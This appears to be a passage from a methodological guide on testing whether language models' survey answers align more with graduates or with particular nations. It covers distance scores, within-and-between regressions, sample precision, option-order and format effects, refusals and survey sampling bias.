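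The next step is to score the model against each respondent. For questions with ordered options, researchers can use Wightman and colleagues' formula to measure how close a person's answers are to the model's. Dividing each distance by the number of options minus one, instead of by the number of options, would give answers at opposite ends of the scale a score of zero.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, researchers should calculate the distance for each run and average the distances. Averaging the model's answers first could produce an answer that the model never gives.

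### Comparing graduates with graduates

The most informative result is a table of how close the model is to graduates and to non-graduates in each country, with margins of error. This requires no regression. The table should also include each group's average answer, because closeness doesn't show whether a group's answers are above or below the model's. If the model answers 8, graduates who average 7 in one country and 9 in another can be equally close to it despite holding different views.

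The number of graduates in the sample limits how precise this table can be. If 10 percent of 1,000 respondents are graduates, the survey has 100 graduates. With a standard deviation of 2.5 on a ten-point scale, the standard error of their mean is:

2.5 / √100 = 0.25

The margin of error is about half a point either way, assuming a simple random sample. But most surveys interview people in clusters, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. The design effect measures how much clustering and weighting increase the variance. Gallup's *World Poll Dataset Details* (2025) lists design effects of 1.42 for a sample of 1,000 people in Cambodia and 2.17 for one in Chad. If these figures also applied to graduates, the standard error would rise to 0.30 in Cambodia and 0.37 in Chad. The World Values Survey (WVS) allows for this by setting a target for the effective sample, which Haerpfer, Inglehart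 and colleagues (2020) give as 1,200 in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set*. The WVS required at least 1,500 in the largest countries.

Comparing education gaps requires more data than comparing graduates' means, because four averages contribute to the error instead of two. With 1,000 respondents from A and 1,000 from C, the difference between the two countries' gaps has a standard error of about 0.31. That is enough to distinguish the shared-graduate population, in which C's gap is 4 points wider than A's, from the additive one, in which the gaps are equal. A study of this size could easily miss a difference of half a point.

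For a single question, Wang calculated that 685 respondents per country give an 80 percent chance of detecting a within-country correlation of 0.11. If 10 percent of respondents are graduates and the standard deviation of answers is 2.5 points, that correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 points between graduates and non-graduates. Combining many questions gives more precision. In the European data, people's closeness to a model over 45 questions had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the average for 100 graduates would have a standard error of about 0.006, compared with a difference of 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria.

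### The within-and-between regression

A regression can combine the evidence from all the countries and keep two relationships with education apart:

closeness = constant + b1 × (person's education − country's average education) + b2 × (country's average education) + country effect + error

If education is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else, a country's average education is its share of graduates. The coefficient b1 compares graduates with non-graduates from the same country, and b2 compares countries with different shares of graduates. The country effect is whatever else makes a country's people closer to or farther from the model. The regression should treat the country effects as draws from a common distribution, because giving each country its own constant would produce the same b1 but make b2 impossible to estimate.

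If b1 and b2 are equal, countries with more graduates are closer to the model by exactly the amount that the difference between individuals predicts. The gap between the two coefficients measures the error in using country averages to infer differences between individuals. In Robinson's census data, a similar regression of illiteracy on foreign birth would even give the coefficients opposite signs, with b1 positive and b2 negative.

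The table gives the coefficients for the three invented populations, calculated for equally large samples in which everyone gives their group's average answer. Closeness is minus the distance in points.

| | Shared-graduate | National | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1, all countries together | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| b2 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| b1 in A, B and C separately | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

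A study that used only country averages would find 12.9 in every case, which is also the slope of the line from Goodman's method.

The difference b2 − b1 estimates how much closeness varies between countries for people with the same education. In the additive population it is 11.9. The shares of graduates in A and C differ by 0.3, so the regression predicts that a person from A will be about 3.6 points closer to the model than a person from C with the same education, which is correct. In the shared-graduate population, the same calculation gives about 3.1 points, which is wrong for everyone because graduates in the two countries don't differ and non-graduates differ by 4 points.

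The regression fails there because it assumes that the education gap is the same in every country. Letting b1 vary removes this assumption:

closeness = constant + (b1 + country's deviation) × (person's education − country's average education) + b2 × (country's average education) + country effect + error

Provided that the country effects remain, a b1 near zero in every country fits the national hypothesis, and a positive and similar b1 everywhere fits the additive one. The shared-graduate hypothesis needs b1 to be largest in the countries farthest from the model, and by just enough to make graduates equally close everywhere. Researchers can check this with:

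graduates' closeness = country's average closeness + education gap × share of non-graduates

For C in the shared-graduate population, this gives −4.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 0, the same as for A and B.

Letting b1 vary between countries is also statistically safer. If the gap differs between countries and the regression ignores this, the margin of error on b1 will usually be too small.

The estimate of b1 is more trustworthy than the estimate of b2. Because b1 compares people in the same country, factors that affect them all equally, such as the country's laws or the translation of a question, cannot distort it. Age, income and religion can still distort it, so researchers who want to isolate education should control for these traits, also measured relative to the country's average. Researchers who only want to know whether the model is closer to graduates don't need this adjustment. The estimate of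 b2 depends on a few dozen countries that differ in many ways, so it has all the weaknesses of the country-level regressions on wealth and schooling.

### A precedent for the regression

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) used the same kind of regression to study whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. They asked Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on a topic. They then correlated the share of imagined people in favour of each topic with the real shares in the WVS and its European sister survey.

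Their regression gave each model its own random intercept, because some models match human opinion better overall, and included a measure of how consistent a model's answers were across repeated questions. Consistency had a large coefficient (0.62). Better language skills were associated with values closer to human ones in all four languages for Gemma, but only in English for OpenAI's models. A study of class and nation that tests several models should include both the random intercepts and the consistency measure, since random variation in a model's answers can otherwise look like a difference in values.

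The regression has no term for a person's education because each outcome is a model's alignment with a whole population: a country, the speakers of a language, or the world. It therefore cannot show whether a model that matches American values better than Danish ones when answering in Danish is equally far from Danish graduates and other Danes. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that comparing values at the national level may be too simple. Their survey data record education, so they could calculate the share of Danish graduates in favour of each topic without collecting new model responses.

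### The order and format of the answer options

All of these comparisons depend on the model's answers, which can change even when the question's meaning stays the same. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, and separately changed whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

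A shift of that size, about one point on a scale from 1 to 10, can reverse a finding about class. Suppose a change of format moves the model in the shared-graduate population from 8 to 7. In A, the model then matches non-graduates exactly and is one point from graduates. In C, it is still closer to graduates, one point from them and four from non-graduates. The model would seem closer to non-graduates in A and to graduates in C only because the researcher had reordered the options.

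Country results can also depend on the order of the answer options. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with Bangladeshi answers fell from 80 to 40 percent when they reversed the options. The test had only ten questions, so the drop amounts to four questions. Their prompts also described a highly educated, middle-class man from the country, so the test measured how the model imitated such a man and could not separate nation from class.

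A common remedy is to ask each question with the scale in both directions and average the results, as *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) does. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) points out that the average is correct only if the bias is equally strong in both directions, so researchers should also report the two results separately. If the order of the countries or the sign of the education gap changes when the scale is reversed, the study has not established that result.

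Models can also misread which end of a scale is which. In Wang's simulations, Qwen ranked countries roughly backwards on 11 of 42 questions. Ten of these were reverse-numbered, so that a higher number meant, for example, less agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation between the simulated and real country means was −0.82. The prompts had given most scales as bare numbers, and the country name had tended to make the ranking worse. When Wang named both ends of the scale in words, the country name improved the ranking on eight of the ten reverse-numbered questions tested. A similar mistake about the scale in a default answer could make a tolerant model look closest to the least tolerant people in the survey.

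Yes-or-no wording creates another bias. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded neutral English questions with options A and B as yes-or-no questions, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. If people with less schooling are more likely to agree with a survey statement regardless of its content, a model that leans toward "no" will look closer to graduates, even if that lean comes only from the wording. Questions that offer two opposing statements avoid much of this problem.

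### Prompting, decoding and relations between answers

How researchers generate a model's answers can matter more than the nationality of the people the model is compared with. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tested four small open models on 143 WVS questions. It compared prompts that asked only for a number with prompts that asked for reasoning first. It also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, with sampling, which can pick less probable words.

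When Mistral reasoned first and the researcher sampled its answers, their mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about the difference between some Western countries, though the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009. With greedy decoding, Mistral's difference from the American averages was 0.188, more than twice the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

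The paper recommends reasoning prompts and at least 100 samples. Most of the earlier studies it reviews used between one and ten samples, or took only the most probable answer. A study that aims to describe what users receive should use the settings that users have. Either way, the settings must be the same for every comparison, because otherwise a difference between two models could come from decoding.

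A model can also match a population's average answers while misrepresenting which opinions go together. The paper correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across runs for each model, then measured how much these sets of correlations differed. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations but 1.1 to 2.1 between models and humans. With the settings that brought it closest to the American averages, Mistral had a distance of 1.62, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than those of real Americans.

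In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) found a related problem in ten countries. Some models' answers did not form a coherent consensus where people's answers did, and other models' answers agreed far too much.

Even when individuals are scored, a model could be close to graduates on average while combining opinions that few graduates hold together, because each person's score only adds up the distances on separate questions. To check, researchers can compare the correlations among graduates' answers with those among the model's answers. This requires the model to answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation. If every question starts a new conversation, as in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, the model has no earlier answers to be consistent with.

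### Midpoint answers and refusals

A model that often gives answers near the middle of the scale will seem closer to graduates if graduates avoid the ends of the scale, and closer to Japan if Japanese respondents do.

Including a neutral option can determine the result. Khan and colleagues repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed to value the lives of people in some countries above those in others. With four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o again favored some of the 11 countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A forced choice can still reveal a slight tendency, but researchers who report one should also report that the model chose the neutral option when it was available.

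To allow for midpoint answers, researchers can score an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint, as Wightman and colleagues did, and subtract each person's closeness to it from their closeness to the real model. If the real model also gives only midpoint answers, the result is zero for everybody. When a study compares whole distributions, the equivalent control is an imaginary model that chooses every option equally often. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that, after correction for the order of the options, models of that time chose the options about equally often whatever the question. They were therefore closest to the American subgroups whose answers were most evenly spread across the options.

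A midpoint answer also differs from a refusal. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) notes that most tests force a choice from a fixed scale, and that a neutral category is ambiguous and cannot replace the option of not answering. When Kabir and colleagues let models answer freely, 5 to 7 percent of the answers for the United States and about 5 percent for Germany took no position the researchers could classify, often because the model responded that it had no opinions as an AI. No such answers occurred for Bangladesh, or for any country when the models had to choose an option.

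If refusals are more common on some subjects than others, they can change how important nationality looks relative to class. Countries differ most on subjects such as homosexuality and abortion, so if a model refuses those questions, nationality will look less important in the answers that remain. Researchers should report refusals for each question, use the same questions for every model, and check whether the result changes when they leave out questions that any model often refused.

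### People whom surveys miss

Errors in the human data can have the same effect as errors in the model's answers. Surveys often reach too few poor, rural or less educated people, and this problem has been worst in some of the countries that matter most for the shared-graduate hypothesis.

IHSN's *WV2_Results* (2018), a technical record of the WVS's second wave, describes several such samples from around 1990. In India, literate people made up 90 percent of the sample but slightly less than half the population. In Nigeria, 90 percent of interviews were with urban and literate people, and interviewers visited rural areas only within 100 kilometres of a city. The Chilean sample covered a central region where incomes were about 40 percent above the national average. Current alignment scores mostly use later waves, but comparisons of values over time may still include these samples.

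Weights can correct the mix of people in a sample. IHSN's *Interviewer instructions* explains that the WVS weights give less-educated respondents in such countries more influence, and that more-educated people were usually overrepresented. But heavy weights make the results less precise. If half of Indians were illiterate but only 250 of the 2,500 respondents were, each illiterate respondent would have to count nine times as much as a literate one. The weighted sample would be about as informative as a simple random sample of 900. Weighting the answers of rural Nigerians who live near a city also cannot show how those who live far from one would answer.

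This is still a problem in rich countries. SHARE Berlin's *Education bias in probability-based surveys* reviewed 67 German surveys from 2000 to 2023 and found that people with less formal education were consistently under-represented, especially in telephone and web surveys. The bias could therefore grow as surveys replace home interviews with questionnaires that people complete alone.

Suppose graduates make up 10 percent of C in the shared-graduate population but 30 percent of the survey sample, and the researcher uses no weights. C's mean rises from 3.5 to 4.5, so the country looks a point closer to the model than it is. The separate averages for graduates and non-graduates don't change, which is another advantage of comparing graduates with graduates. Separating the groups doesn't help if the graduates who respond differ from those who don't, or if the survey reaches only the most urban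 non-graduates. In the second case, the education gap in C will probably look too small, which makes the shared-graduate hypothesis look weaker than it should.

Missing answers can have a similar effect. According to the same record, rural and illiterate respondents often reply "do not know". If a researcher drops these replies, the remaining non-graduates may be the ones most like graduates. Reporting the share of missing answers by education in each country is a useful check.

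### The choice of questions

In Europe, comparing the same respondents and models can reveal mainly a national bias or mainly a social one, depending on the questions. Researchers should therefore choose the questions before they see the results and report the results for each topic separately.

Results on a few subjects are also a poor guide to results on the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions of Hofstede's later framework, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, both for the real countries and for the models' imitations of them. A model that is close to Sweden on sexuality and religion may therefore not be close to it on work or money.

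Pooling questions can also create apparent agreement. In Wang's study, the correlation between simulated and real averages was 0.822 across all countries and questions combined, but the median correlation for single questions was 0.443. Questions with longer scales have higher averages for people and models alike, so the pooled figure partly reflects scale length. Researchers should calculate correlations across countries for one question at a time, and put answers on a common scale before combining questions into a closeness score.

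### Wording the result

The last step is to describe the result in a sentence that identifies the people, the questions and the comparison. Each sentence in the table applies only if the finding holds after the checks above.

| Finding | Sentence it licenses |
|---|---|
| The model is nearest to Sweden's mean, and the study has no individual scores | "On these questions, the model's answers are closer to the Swedish average than to any other national average in the survey." |
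| Graduates are closer than non-graduates in nearly every country | "Within nearly every country surveyed, the model is closer to graduates than to other people." |
| Graduates are about equally close in all countries, and non-graduates are not | "The model is about equally close to graduates in all the countries surveyed." |
| The education gap is similar everywhere, and graduates still differ between countries | "Country and education are both associated with closeness to the model." |
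| Countries differ, and there is no education gap in any of them | "Closeness to the model differs by country but not by education." |
| The nearest country changes when the options are in reverse order | "The model has no stable nearest country on these questions." |

None of these sentences gives a cause, and the wording "associated with" is deliberate.

Tao and colleagues' measurements support this statement: "On ten survey questions in English, GPT-4o's average position on the cultural map was 0.20 units from Finland's national average and 4.10 units from Jordan's. We did not compare it separately with graduates and non-graduates in either country, and we did not test why its answers differ from the Jordanian average." They do not support the typical overclaim that "GPT-4o holds the values of Westerners, because Westerners wrote most of its training data."
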